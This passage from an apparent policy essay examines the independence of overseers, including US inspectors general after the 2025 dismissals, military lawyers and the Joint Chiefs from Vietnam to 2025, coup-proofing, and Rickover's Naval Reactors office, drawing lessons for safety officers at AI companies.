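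When Soskin wrote, the Supreme Court recognised two exceptions to the president's power to remove officers. Congress could protect members of expert commissions and "inferior officers" with limited duties who work under a superior. The first exception doesn't cover inspectors general, who aren't members of a commission. Soskin argued that they aren't inferior officers either, because they have broad powers and an appeals court had described the agency head's supervision of them as "nominal".

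An inspector general's independence from the agency head is the Act's main strength, but it also makes the post look more like a principal office whose holder the president must be able to dismiss. An inspector general whom the secretary closely supervised could have more legal protection from the president but would be a much weaker check on the secretary.

Soskin saw value in independence. He argued that an inspector general's high rank lets them stand in a room with a Cabinet secretary and say "no". But he thought that inspectors general stayed in office from one president to the next by a tradition founded "in presidential respect rather than in law", and he had warned colleagues that they would endanger it if they seemed to favour one administration's priorities.

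One reply is that the Act doesn't limit whom the president may remove, or why. It requires only a month's notice and an explanation, which arguably makes the president more accountable, because Congress and voters can then judge the reasons. Another is that much of an inspector general's job is finding and reporting facts that Congress needs to write laws and budgets. Reyes called the constitutional question "a close call" because inspectors general "do not fit cleanly into either category" of officer.

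The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, helped the president's side. By six votes to three, the Court held that Congress can't require the president to have good cause for dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and it overruled the 1935 precedent behind the exception for commissions. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the majority left the treatment of inferior officers open. The majority also described an agency as exercising executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. An audit of a department's own spending doesn't do that, though a subpoena to a contractor may. The dissenting justices thought the historical evidence was much more mixed than the majority claimed.

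On the same day, the Court sided with Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to dismiss as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, notes that the government had failed to let her argue her case. The majority refused to let a president remove a governor "without any notice before, and without any judicial check after" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the majority relied on the central bank's distinct history, and inspectors general, whose office Congress created in 1978, would struggle to claim anything similar.

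After *Slaughter*, courts would probably strike down a law that let presidents dismiss Senate-confirmed inspectors general only for good cause. The notice rule has a better chance of surviving because it leaves the decision with the president, but Reyes's ruling shows that it gives inspectors general little protection.

The staff under an inspector general may now have firmer legal protection than their chief. In October 2026 another federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled for Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor whom the Department of Justice had dismissed by an email that cited Article II. Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, explained that civil service law allows such dismissals only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond. Comey alleged that she was really dismissed because of her father, James Comey, the former FBI director and an opponent of Trump. The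 government had argued that the law takes away presidential power. Furman wrote that accepting this argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (quoted in Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). The same law covers millions of federal employees, including most auditors and investigators, though a higher court could disagree with him.

### The inspectors' council

The offices share a body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains their staff and hosts their reports. One of its committees investigates complaints against inspectors general. *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), by GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, reviewed 460 cases and completed 15 investigation reports.

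At the start of October 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's funding. The council's website went down, along with more than two dozen sites it ran for individual offices, including some that took reports from whistleblowers. A spokesperson for the budget office said the inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan". Grassley and another Republican senator, Susan Collins, warned that important work against fraud would stop.

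The council survived, and in spring 2026 its members chose as their leader Cheryl Mason, whom Trump had appointed to replace one of the officials he dismissed. Trump's eight new appointees were a small minority of the membership, so other members presumably voted for her too. By August a bill was moving through the House that would abolish the council and give some of its work to the budget office that had cut off its funds. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*, reported in September that former leaders of the council had proposed reforms of their own.

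### The replacements

By spring 2026, the Senate had confirmed eight new inspectors general, at Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Defense, Health and Human Services, Labor, the Small Business Administration, the CIA and the wider intelligence community. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* describes them, on the whole, as unusually close to the president or to the heads of their agencies.

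Mason is the clearest example of a personal tie. She was a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs, Doug Collins, until Trump nominated her to check Collins's department. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, a news investigation from August 2026, relies mostly on anonymous employees, four of whom said she boasted of her relationship with Collins at virtually every meeting. But she confirmed several of the changes herself:

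- She ended the public alerts that the office used to issue about urgent problems, after Collins's office complained that they distracted senior staff. She said the alerts were burdensome and had little effect.
- She stopped giving Congress a week's notice of reports and offering to brief it in advance.
- She put off raising concerns about staff cuts until the department had set out its workforce goals more clearly.

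Drafts that NOTUS obtained also show that she removed sections on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the health system. She told staff the subject was outside the report's scope. Mason says she passes on Collins's concerns but makes the final decisions herself, and that the work isn't about "gotcha".

An employee said Mason had asked whether staff could take problems to the department's leaders without writing about them publicly. Some people would defend that as the benefit of a personal tie, since a trusted insider can get a problem fixed quietly. Brian Harrison, a career official whom Trump made acting inspector general at Housing and Urban Development, made a similar case to staff, saying the post's independence is "intended to lessen friction, not increase friction". There is no public evidence of what Mason's private access has achieved. The Act requires reports to Congress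 as well as to the secretary, so an inspector general who only warns in private does only part of the job.

At the Department of Defense, Platte Moring, who was a political appointee in Trump's first term, froze a staff proposal to examine military strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become highly political. At Health and Human Services, T. March Bell has described the role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump" and those of the department's head.

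Other cases fit the pattern less neatly. Steven Stebbins, a career official who was acting inspector general at the Defense Department before Moring, issued a very critical report on Secretary Pete Hegseth's part in a leak of military plans through the messaging app Signal. Both parties' leaders on a Senate committee had requested the inquiry. Cuffari, despite his record, investigated a $220 million advertising campaign by the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, and told Congress in March 2026 that her team had "systematically obstructed" his office.

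Anthony D'Esposito's case is the most puzzling. He and Lori Chavez-DeRemer served together in Congress as Republicans, and he became inspector general of the Department of Labor while she was its secretary. According to Executive Functions, his office aggressively investigated allegations that she had misused travel money and had an inappropriate relationship with a staff member, and several people around her lost their jobs. But NOTUS reports that almost as soon as he arrived, he dismissed the career official leading the inquiry into the relationship. By August 2026, Chavez-DeRemer had left the government and his office still hadn't published its findings.

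One possible explanation for the conduct of Cuffari and D'Esposito is that the secretary supervises an inspector general but the president can remove one. An inspector general who depends on the president may therefore be free to pursue a secretary, particularly one the president has tired of, and Executive Functions suggests that the White House wanted Noem out. This explanation fits D'Esposito less well, because Chavez-DeRemer seemed to be in favour when he began. In August he appeared with Trump at a campaign event in New York and urged people to vote Republican, so there is little doubt about his political loyalty.

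Most of the Senate-confirmed posts were still vacant in spring 2026, and the 2022 rule on acting heads has worked better than the rule on removal. Executive Functions found that Trump had followed it each time he passed over a deputy, though he told Congress he was complying as a courtesy. The rule still let him replace one eligible person with another. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at Education, complained in 2025 of "unreasonable denials and delays" in getting information about staff cuts, and Trump replaced her soon afterwards. But the rule has kept outsiders with no experience of the work from becoming acting heads. Permanent replacements need Senate confirmation, which Mason and the others received.

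### Fewer audits and investigations

*Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, compared the output of inspectors general at Cabinet departments from October 2025 to March 2026 with their six-month average for 2020 to 2024. It presented the results alongside the fall in staff between December 2024 and May 2026.

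| Inspector general's office | Staff | Investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% |

Audit reports fell by 15% on average, and by 66% at Education.

These figures are better evidence about staffing than about personal ties. None of the eight new Senate-confirmed inspectors general led any of the three offices where investigative reports fell most. The six months also included a 43-day government shutdown. Fear may have contributed, since employees at several offices told NOTUS that colleagues were keeping quiet to avoid attention, but the counts don't show whether the declines came from fear or from a shortage of auditors.

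Totals for the whole federal government fell much less. According to CIGIE's *2025 Annual Report to the President*, inspectors general issued 1,999 reports in the year to September 2025, down from 2,042 the year before, and criminal prosecutions rose from 3,675 to 3,957. But that year began almost four months before the dismissals, and a prosecution can take years to prepare, so much of this work was probably done under the dismissed inspectors general.

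The number of reports also doesn't show what they are about. Broadwater (2026), in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*, found that some of the new inspectors general were investigating alleged fraud in the states instead of their own agencies. Two of them had criticised the Democratic governor of California and the attorney general of New York, both opponents of Trump. Looking for fraud in federally funded state programmes is a legitimate part of the work and may save a lot of money, but an office can also stay busy with such cases without examining its department's secretary.

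## Military advisers and lawyers in 1964–65 and 2025

A US president can remove a general from a post more easily than an inspector general, whose removal legally requires a month's notice. Generals must obey the president, but they must also say so when they think a plan is bad. In 1964 and 1965 the heads of the armed services obeyed President Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam but did little to press their doubts on him or Congress. In February 2025 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the country's highest-ranking officer and the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

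### Obedience, the oath and unlawful orders

Military orders run from the president to the secretary of defence, and then to the commanders who direct operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, mainly the heads of the services, are advisers outside this chain of command. Under the U.S. Code (2024), members may advise the president on their own judgement, and the chairman must pass on a member's disagreement together with his own advice. Another part of the U.S. Code ranks the chairman above every other officer but gives him no command over the forces. He has a four-year term, which the president can end at any time.

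Every U.S. military officer swears to "support and defend the Constitution", in an oath that doesn't mention the president. Enlisted soldiers also swear to obey the president's orders, but only in accordance with military law. From August 1934, German soldiers, by contrast, swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. Some German officers later gave that oath as their reason for not joining plots against him.

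US military law presumes that an order is lawful, and punishes soldiers who disobey, unless the order plainly requires a crime. Obedience is not a defense if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, although he said he had been following orders.

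The duty to refuse unlawful orders is narrow. A soldier who refuses an order that a court later finds lawful can go to prison, and an order to carry out a hopeless strategy is usually lawful. The duty to give candid advice covers the much larger number of plans that are legal but unwise.

Even the narrow duty to refuse illegal orders is now politically contentious. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress published a video reminding troops that they can refuse such orders. Hegseth formally censured Kelly, who sued him. Prosecutors then tried to charge all six, but a grand jury refused to indict them, according to the ABA Journal.

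Few commanders can judge the law of war by themselves, so they rely on military lawyers, known as judge advocates. West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, quotes the usual description of the relationship: "JAGs advise; commanders decide." Federal law bars Defense Department staff from interfering with the lawyers' independent advice, but commanders can still ignore it, and the law doesn't protect the lawyers' jobs. Lawyers can put their dissent on record, which may matter if someone investigates.

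### Johnson, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs

The best-known account of how the chiefs failed is *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) by H. R. McMaster, an Army officer who later became Trump's national security adviser. Krulak (1997) notes in *Ignorance and Arrogance Exposed* that McMaster spent five years researching the book through interviews, officials' papers, presidential archives and tapes of telephone calls.

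President John F. Kennedy had come to distrust the Joint Chiefs of Staff after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The next year he made Maxwell Taylor their chairman. Taylor was a retired general who had been Kennedy's military adviser in the White House, and he was a friend of the president's brother Robert. In his memoir, Taylor wrote that a chairman should be a "true believer" in the administration's policy, or at least be confident that it would listen to the chiefs.

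Johnson inherited Taylor when he became president in November 1963. Braestrup's review of *Dereliction of Duty* describes a meeting early in 1964 at which the chiefs told Johnson he could only "win or get out" of Vietnam. Johnson answered that he had to win the election first. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he insisted on agreement among his advisers, particularly in the military, which he distrusted.

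President Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, offered a plan that was easier to agree on. The United States would start with limited attacks on North Vietnam and increase them step by step until the North's leaders gave up. Most of the Joint Chiefs thought this would fail and wanted much heavier attacks from the start, so their dissent was mostly an argument for a bigger war.

According to McMaster, Taylor played down the chiefs' objections in his reports and misled the chiefs about what the president intended. The chiefs' disagreements made this easier. The Air Force and the Marines had more faith in bombing, while the Army doubted that bombing alone could work. In July 1964 Taylor went to Saigon as ambassador, and Earle Wheeler, an Army general whom Taylor had recommended, took over as chairman.

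At a meeting on 22 July 1965, General Wallace Greene of the Marines told Johnson that the war in Vietnam would take five years and 500,000 troops. Six days later Johnson announced an increase to 125,000 and didn't mobilise the reserves, though the chiefs had thought it necessary. None of the chiefs objected in public. McMaster argues that they hoped to get more troops and fewer restrictions once the war was under way, and that they helped Johnson hide its likely cost from Congress.

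Taylor had plenty of access to the president and wasn't afraid to speak. His tie to the White House did damage because, as chairman, he could decide how much the president heard from everyone else. A safety officer who collects other people's warnings for a chief executive has the same power. Congress addressed this in 1986 by requiring the chairman to pass on members' disagreements. The rule helps only if members tell the chairman they disagree and the chairman obeys it.

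### Whether candour would have changed the decision

McMaster's readers disagree about whom he blames most. Kirkus Reviews puts Johnson first, while Schake (2017), in *Dereliction of Duty Reconsidered*, thinks he especially blames the chiefs. A reader at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the book reflected as badly on the presidents and their closest advisers as on the chiefs. Krulak praised McMaster's conclusions, but he wasn't a neutral judge because he had worked for the Joint Chiefs in the early 1960s.

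Other historians doubt that the president lacked honest advice. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that presidents heard plenty of pessimism and chose to do the minimum needed to avoid defeat. Fredrik Logevall's *Choosing War* (1999) similarly argues that Johnson had real alternatives and rejected them. Greene's estimate of 22 July supports both books, since Johnson heard it and went ahead. So does Taylor's advice as ambassador. In early 1965 he repeatedly advised against sending combat troops, and Johnson overruled him, although Taylor was one of the generals he trusted most.

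Robert Buzzanco's *Masters of War* (1996) is more critical of the officers. Buzzanco found that many of them privately doubted the war could be won. He argues that they asked for measures Johnson was bound to refuse, such as mobilising the reserves, partly so that civilians would take the blame. If so, the chiefs were not simply silenced by Taylor and McNamara.

These objections weaken the claim that frank advice would have kept the United States out of the war, but they leave the claim about Congress largely intact. Members of Congress had to vote for the money without having Greene's estimate. Senate committees now ask nominees for senior military posts to promise to give their personal views when asked, even if those views differ from the administration's. A chief who keeps that promise can inform Congress without resigning or disobeying anyone.

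### The dismissals of February 2025

Trump dismissed General CQ Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on 21 February 2025, about 16 months into Brown's term. Hegseth then dismissed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, and General James Slife, the Air Force's second-in-command. President Biden had nominated all three to their posts (Scribner, 2026, *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth*). Hegseth had suggested firing Brown for promoting diversity policies and had called Franchetti a "DEI hire".

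The Army's top lawyer, Lieutenant General Joseph Berger, and his Air Force counterpart, Lieutenant General Charles Plummer, lost their posts at the same time. Some reports count three lawyers because Hegseth also asked for nominations for the Navy's post. But the Navy's top lawyer had already stepped down, and *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), a Military.com report, says the officer standing in for him stayed.

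Explaining the dismissals, Hegseth told reporters that the lawyers weren't "well-suited" to give recommendations on lawful orders and that he didn't want them to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", the Associated Press reported. Employers who dismiss a safety officer usually give a reason other than the officer's objections, as HBOS did with Paul Moore. Hegseth came close to saying that he dismissed the lawyers because they were likely to object.

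Bertrand reported for CNN, in *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits*, that Berger questioned the use of Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement in January 2025. The department's acting general counsel told him to stop meddling in state affairs. In early February Berger's office questioned the legality of dismissing large numbers of recently hired civilian staff, and the acting general counsel refused to discuss it. On 14 February a right-wing social media account accused Berger of breaking Hegseth's rules on diversity programmes. The Army denied it, and Hegseth fired him a week later. The sources for the private exchanges are anonymous, and Hegseth's office didn't answer specific questions about them.

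Hegseth's distrust of military lawyers goes back to Iraq, where he led a platoon in 2005. He wrote that lawyers there told his soldiers not to shoot a man carrying a rocket-propelled grenade unless he was aiming it at them. He thought such advice would get soldiers killed. A defense secretary can reasonably think that lawyers have become too cautious and ask for different rules of engagement, but removing the lawyers doesn't change the law.

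#### The successors

Trump chose Dan Caine, a retired three-star Air Force general, to replace Brown. The law requires a chairman to have been vice chairman, head of a service or head of a combatant command, unless the president waives the requirement in the national interest. Caine had held none of these posts, and Hegseth declined to explain the choice. Trump had met Caine in Iraq in 2018 and liked to say that Caine had put on a "Make America Great Again" hat. Caine told senators he had never worn one. He also told them in writing that he valued the independence of military lawyers and had relied on their candid advice throughout his career.

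The interviews for the lawyers' posts were more openly political. According to Bertrand's sources, Hegseth's staff asked candidates more about their views of Biden's policies on Covid vaccination and transgender troops than about how they interpreted the law. *Bobby Christine Named U.S. Judge Advocate General* (2025), from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, reports that the Army job went to Christine, a National Guard general who had been a US attorney in Trump's first term. Christine was also an experienced military lawyer, so his appointment isn't clear evidence that politics outweighed merit.

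Tim Parlatore, Hegseth's own lawyer, had a much stronger personal tie to him. He rejoined the Navy Reserve in March 2025, and Hegseth had him coordinate an overhaul of the military legal system.

Hegseth also lowered the rank of the top lawyers' posts from three stars to two. Congress had raised the rank to three stars in 2008 because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the services' senior lawyers had warned against torturing detainees but were often too junior to attend the meetings where officials discussed it. A former senior defence official told Bertrand that a two-star officer in a high-level meeting sits against the wall, not at the table. This parallels the studies of bank risk officers, which associated higher rank with lower risk.

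#### Later removals

| Officer | Post | Left | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph McGee | Chief planner, Joint Staff | Autumn 2025 | Months of reported clashes with Hegseth |
| Alvin Holsey | Head of Southern Command | Late 2025 | Retired about two years early |
| Randy George | Head of the Army | April 2026 | Hegseth reportedly told him to step down |
| Christopher Donahue | Head of the Army in Europe and Africa | July 2026 | Hegseth reportedly opposed extending his career |
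| Eric Widmar | Legal adviser to the chairman | Announced July 2026 | Family reasons, according to Widmar |
| Brett Sylvia | Chief planner, Joint Staff | October 2026 | None announced |

George left a few weeks after the war with Iran began. Sylvia, who had replaced McGee, lost the job while Trump was considering whether to resume the fighting, according to Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*. Widmar's case is a reason not to count every exit as a purge, because he told Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, that the job had kept him apart from his wife for two years.

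Hegseth wanted fewer generals in any case. He said in September 2026 that about one in five generals and admirals had left through firings or cuts to posts, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"* (2026). But he also influenced who was promoted. Trump nominated Christopher LaNeve, who had been Hegseth's senior military assistant, for the Army's second-highest post. Hegseth also blocked or delayed at least 80 promotions of senior officers, more than half of them women or Black, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A General and an Admiral Discuss the Pentagon Purge* (2026).

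#### Effects on legal advice

An Army lawyer told Bertrand that "No JAG is trying to rock the boat or get noticed", and two lawyers said they had become nervous about giving independent opinions. Another lawyer said that top military lawyers usually can't stay out of politics because they have to defend or oppose policies. A Navy lawyer still saw a reason to follow the law, since a later administration might look at what the lawyers had approved.

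The clearest test so far is the campaign of strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, which began in September 2025. Several current and former military lawyers told Bertrand that the strikes didn't appear lawful. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that no lawyer involved had questioned them. Both statements could be true if the lawyers who spoke to Bertrand weren't involved. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One (2026) that serving colleagues weren't being asked to contribute to the legal opinions on the strikes or on Iran, and that civilians wrote them and handed them down. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), General Gregory Guillot, who heads the command for North America, told the Senate in March 2026 that he had seen no evidence that anyone was sidelining the lawyers. Guillot was serving under Hegseth when he testified, and Lepper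 belongs to a group that campaigns against Hegseth's changes.

If Lepper is right, the dismissals affected the lawyers' willingness to speak and would also have lowered *a* in the earlier arithmetic, the chance of learning about a problem, because lawyers can't notice or object to problems in plans they never see.

Congress responded with a weak rule, which Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) described before it passed. If the secretary removes a top lawyer before the end of a term, he must tell Congress why within five days of the removal. For inspectors general, the explanation is due a month before the dismissal. One former military lawyer feared that the Pentagon would offer a generic reason, such as the "loss of trust and confidence" that the services often cite.

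West wants Congress to go further by restoring the third star and allowing removal only for good cause. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission makes a for-cause rule legally risky, and the president's role as commander-in-chief would strengthen the case against it. A rank requirement would be easier to defend in court because Congress has set the rank before.

### When leaders prefer loyal officers

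Rulers who fear a coup often deliberately promote loyal officers over able ones, split command between rival forces, and limit joint training. Political scientists call these measures coup-proofing.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq during their 1980–88 war. It examines how each regime handled promotion, training, command and the flow of information, and how its units fought. South Vietnam's leaders, who faced repeated coups in the 1960s, promoted for loyalty and kept officers from working together. North Vietnam's leaders had little reason to fear their own officers, and they built a better army with fewer resources.

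Iraq offers the most useful comparison because the ruler stayed the same. Saddam Hussein ran his army to prevent coups and did badly against Iran. After Iran took the al-Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave able commanders more freedom and allowed serious training. Iraq retook al-Faw in 1988 and won a series of battles. Better command doesn't fully explain these victories, because Iran was exhausted and Iraq was using chemical weapons on a large scale. In a statistical study of wars between states from 1967 to 1999, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) also found that armies with more coup-proofing than their opponents fought less effectively.

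Daniel Mattingly's *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2024) uses data on thousands of appointments in China's army. It finds that Chinese leaders favoured officers with personal ties to them when they felt threatened at home, and put more weight on military experience when the threat came from abroad. The data cover promotions, but China has fought no major war since 1979, so nobody knows how much ability the leaders gave up. Personal ties don't guarantee loyalty or honesty. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled two of its most senior officers, He Weidong and Miao Hua, for corruption. Both had served in Fujian province when Xi Jinping worked there and had risen quickly under him.

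A simple example with invented figures shows why a ruler's choice of general can be rational. Suppose a ruler loses power after a coup or a lost war. A loyal general has a 1% chance of staging a coup and would lose a war 60% of the time. An able general has a 5% chance of staging a coup and would lose a war 30% of the time. Adding the two risks for each general ignores the small chance that both happen.

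| Chance of war | Risk with the loyal general | Risk with the able general |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% + 3% = 4% | 5% + 1.5% = 6.5% |
| 30% | 1% + 18% = 19% | 5% + 9% = 14% |

The loyal general is the better choice if the chance of war is below about 13%. Above that, the ruler needs someone who can fight, which fits what Saddam did in 1986. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) argued that ability and loyalty may conflict because an able adviser is better at judging whether a plot would succeed, and so is more dangerous to a weak ruler.

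A US president or a chief executive may fear an adviser who leaks, delays a favourite project or persuades others to oppose it. That fear can affect the calculation in the same way as fear of a coup, though a president has little reason to fear a coup and a chief executive has none. The calculation also counts only what the leader stands to lose, so it leaves out soldiers who die under a bad general and would leave out members of the public harmed by an unsafe AI model. A chief executive who thinks an accident unlikely and a quarrel with the safety officer very likely has a selfish reason to appoint a friend, even if everyone else would be better off with a stranger.

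### Resigning in protest

Officers who think a lawful policy is disastrous can advise against it and then carry it out, but some people think they should sometimes resign instead and say why. Harold K. Johnson, the Army's chief of staff in 1965, later said that he should have resigned, and he regretted not doing so as a lapse of moral courage.

Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, argued in *Breaking Ranks* (2010) that officers have a professional duty that goes beyond obedience, and that they must dissent, even by disobeying a legal order, if the order would do serious harm to the country or its forces. On this view, Congress and the voters learn something from a resignation that they couldn't otherwise know, and the threat of one makes a president listen.

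Peter Feaver, a political scientist, replied to such arguments in *Resign in Protest? A Cure Worse Than Most Diseases* (2017). Voters elect presidents to decide on war and peace, and Feaver has long argued that civilians have "a right to be wrong". A general who resigns to stop a policy is trying to control a decision that the constitution gives to civilians. The historian Richard Kohn adds that officers often misread McMaster's book as saying that the chiefs should have resigned. If generals often resigned in protest, presidents would protect themselves by choosing generals who agreed with them, so protests could produce the loyal officer corps that the protesters feared.

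That last argument is somewhat weaker now, because the selection that Kohn and Feaver feared has been under way since 2025 without a wave of protest resignations. Their argument about elections still holds, because Trump was elected. Both sides also agree that an officer should not carry out a plainly criminal order, and neither objects to blunt private advice or truthful answers to Congress.

Holsey announced his retirement while his command was carrying out the boat strikes. The announcement didn't tell Congress his reasons, and outsiders couldn't tell whether he meant it as a protest. Retired officers are freer to speak, but *General Officers and Speaking Truth to Power, In Search of Courage* (NSL4A, 2026) counts only a small group, out of more than 7,000, who have publicly criticised Trump and Hegseth. Kelly's case may help explain why, because retired officers remain subject to military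 law.

### Soldiers and safety officers

Obedience to lawful authority and personal loyalty can look the same for years, until a new leader takes over or the current one breaks the law. An officer who obeys the office will serve the next president equally well and refuse a plainly criminal order from this one, while an officer who is loyal to the person may do neither. Trump's supporters could fairly say that generals who resisted his policies because they preferred Biden's would also have failed to serve a new president equally well. Asking candidates for legal posts about Biden's policies, however, tests for political agreement and gives little evidence of whether they would obey.

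A safety officer's position is most like that of a military lawyer. Both advise a leader who wants to get on with the job, and both are supposed to say what the rules allow, whatever the leader would prefer. The leader can usually overrule or replace them. The head of the US Navy's reactor programme, who can act on safety directly, is a rare exception. Unlike the safety officer, the military lawyer can rely on a body of law that courts enforce. An order to shoot prisoners is a crime whatever the secretary thinks. Releasing a dangerous AI model may break no law, so the company's safety officer can often cite only company policy, which the company can rewrite.

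The duty of obedience carries over much less well to safety officers at AI companies. Generals defer to presidents even on bad policies because voters chose the president and can remove him. The people an AI model might harm didn't choose the company's chief executive and can't vote him out. Feaver's objection to protest therefore hardly applies to a safety officer who tells a regulator or the public about a serious danger, though the officer still owes the company confidentiality on ordinary matters. Safety officers can also resign at any time without facing a court-martial, whereas military lawyers whom the Pentagon assigns as immigration judges can't simply quit, as the ABA Journal points out.

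## Naval Reactors and NASA: safety engineers with and without their own authority

The head of the US Navy's reactor programme can refuse to let a reactor operate, whereas most safety officers can only advise. The post grew up around Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme from the late 1940s until 1982. When he left, President Ronald Reagan wrote the post's main features into an executive order, and Congress later made them law. NASA, the US space agency, employed safety engineers, but for decades they depended on the programmes they were supposed to check. Two official inquiries into space shuttle losses criticised this arrangement.

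### How Rickover kept his job

Rickover was an engineering officer who persuaded the Navy to build nuclear-powered submarines. Many senior officers disliked him because he was rude and went around his superiors. Promotion boards rejected him in 1951 and 1952, and a captain passed over twice normally had to retire. His supporters in Congress objected, and a Senate committee held up the Navy's other promotions until a new board chose him in 1953. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea on reactor power in January 1955.

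From the early 1960s Rickover was past the normal retirement age and stayed on through two-year reappointments. This gave him very little formal protection, since an administration could remove him by letting an appointment lapse. None did so for almost twenty years, largely because he had friends in Congress, such as Senator Henry Jackson, who would have made trouble. He also held a second post at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of reactor research. If the Navy turned down one of his requests, he could have the commission make it instead.

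Rickover's personal ties differed from most of those in the earlier cases. Jo Dawson at HBOS had ties to the executives she had to check, while Rickover's most useful ties were to legislators outside the chain of command, who could protect him from his superiors.

### A network of chosen officers

Rickover interviewed every officer who applied to the nuclear programme, and the interviews were notorious. He sent some candidates to stand in a closet and sat others on a chair with shortened front legs to see how they coped. The captains of nuclear ships and his representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported to him directly. In a speech at Columbia University near the end of his career, he said he wanted to hear their problems in plain English before anyone else could filter them. In the earlier arithmetic, direct reporting raised *a*, the chance of learning about a problem, and he had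 the authority to act on what he heard.

These officers owed their careers to Rickover, like the chief executives' appointees whom Khanna and colleagues linked to fraud. That hardly mattered when he was looking for other people's mistakes, but it would have been dangerous if he had made one himself. In July 1981, during the sea trials of the submarine La Jolla, he was directing a manoeuvre when the boat went out of control and deeper than planned. John Lehman, Reagan's Navy secretary, later cited the episode as a reason for retiring him.

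Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the Navy from 1970 to 1974, thought Rickover used Congress to get expensive nuclear ships when the Navy needed a larger number of cheap ones. Zumwalt was arguing for his own plans, but he had a point. Rickover's expertise in reactor safety gave him no special claim to decide how many ships the country should buy, yet his independence let him influence that decision.

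After Rickover retired, a Navy inquiry found that he had accepted gifts worth about $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines under his supervision. Navy Secretary John Lehman rebuked him in 1985. Rickover said that no gift had ever affected a decision, and he had fought the company hard over its bills. But outsiders had no way to check this, and nobody in his own organisation was well placed to question him.

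Rickover's network probably helped reactor safety more than it endangered it. He chose people for technical ability, expected them to bring him bad news, and understood the news when they did. The network was more dangerous outside reactor safety, and whenever his own judgement was the problem.

### Turning a man into an office

Lehman persuaded Reagan not to reappoint Rickover, who left on 31 January 1982 at the age of 82. The executive order took effect the next day. The Reagan Library (1982) publishes its text, which sets these rules for the programme's director:

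| Subject | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion | The president must approve the choice |
| Term | Eight years | The secretaries of energy and the Navy can end or extend it if both agree |
| Rank | The president nominates a naval officer for admiral, the highest peacetime rank | A civilian director has no set rank |
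| Duties | The director sets and enforces reactor safety standards in both departments | The director also oversees the design, purchase and repair of the reactors |
| Staff | The director must agree to the choice of people who supervise, operate or maintain the reactors | None stated |
| Reporting line | The director reports to the head of the Navy, and to the energy secretary through an assistant secretary | Direct access to both secretaries |

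Most of these rules preserve what Rickover had already won for himself, including his two posts, his say over staff and his access to top officials. The term was new, but the two secretaries can end it early without a reason. A Navy secretary in Lehman's position would now have to persuade the energy secretary as well, though a president who wanted the director out could presumably tell both secretaries to act.

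A later president can easily withdraw an executive order, so Congress passed a law in October 1984 that keeps the order's provisions in force "until changed by law" (US Code, 2012). In December 2025, Congress added the same sentence to the code's armed forces part, under the heading *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The director now reports to the energy secretary through the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, but still has direct access to the secretary, according to the US Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* (2021).

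Some directors have left before the eight years were up. Kinnaird McKee, Rickover's successor, served less than seven. John Richardson left after less than three to become head of the Navy in 2015. An officer with a long term can still hope for another job, though for most directors this one has been the last.

The director decides whether a reactor is safe but also had it designed and built, so the post would fail the test that the European court applied in the X-FAB case. This is less worrying than it sounds because the pressure to get ships to sea comes mainly from the fleet and the shipyards, which the director doesn't run. The director also has strong reasons to care about safety, since a serious reactor accident could close foreign ports to nuclear ships and perhaps end the programme.

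### What the safety record shows

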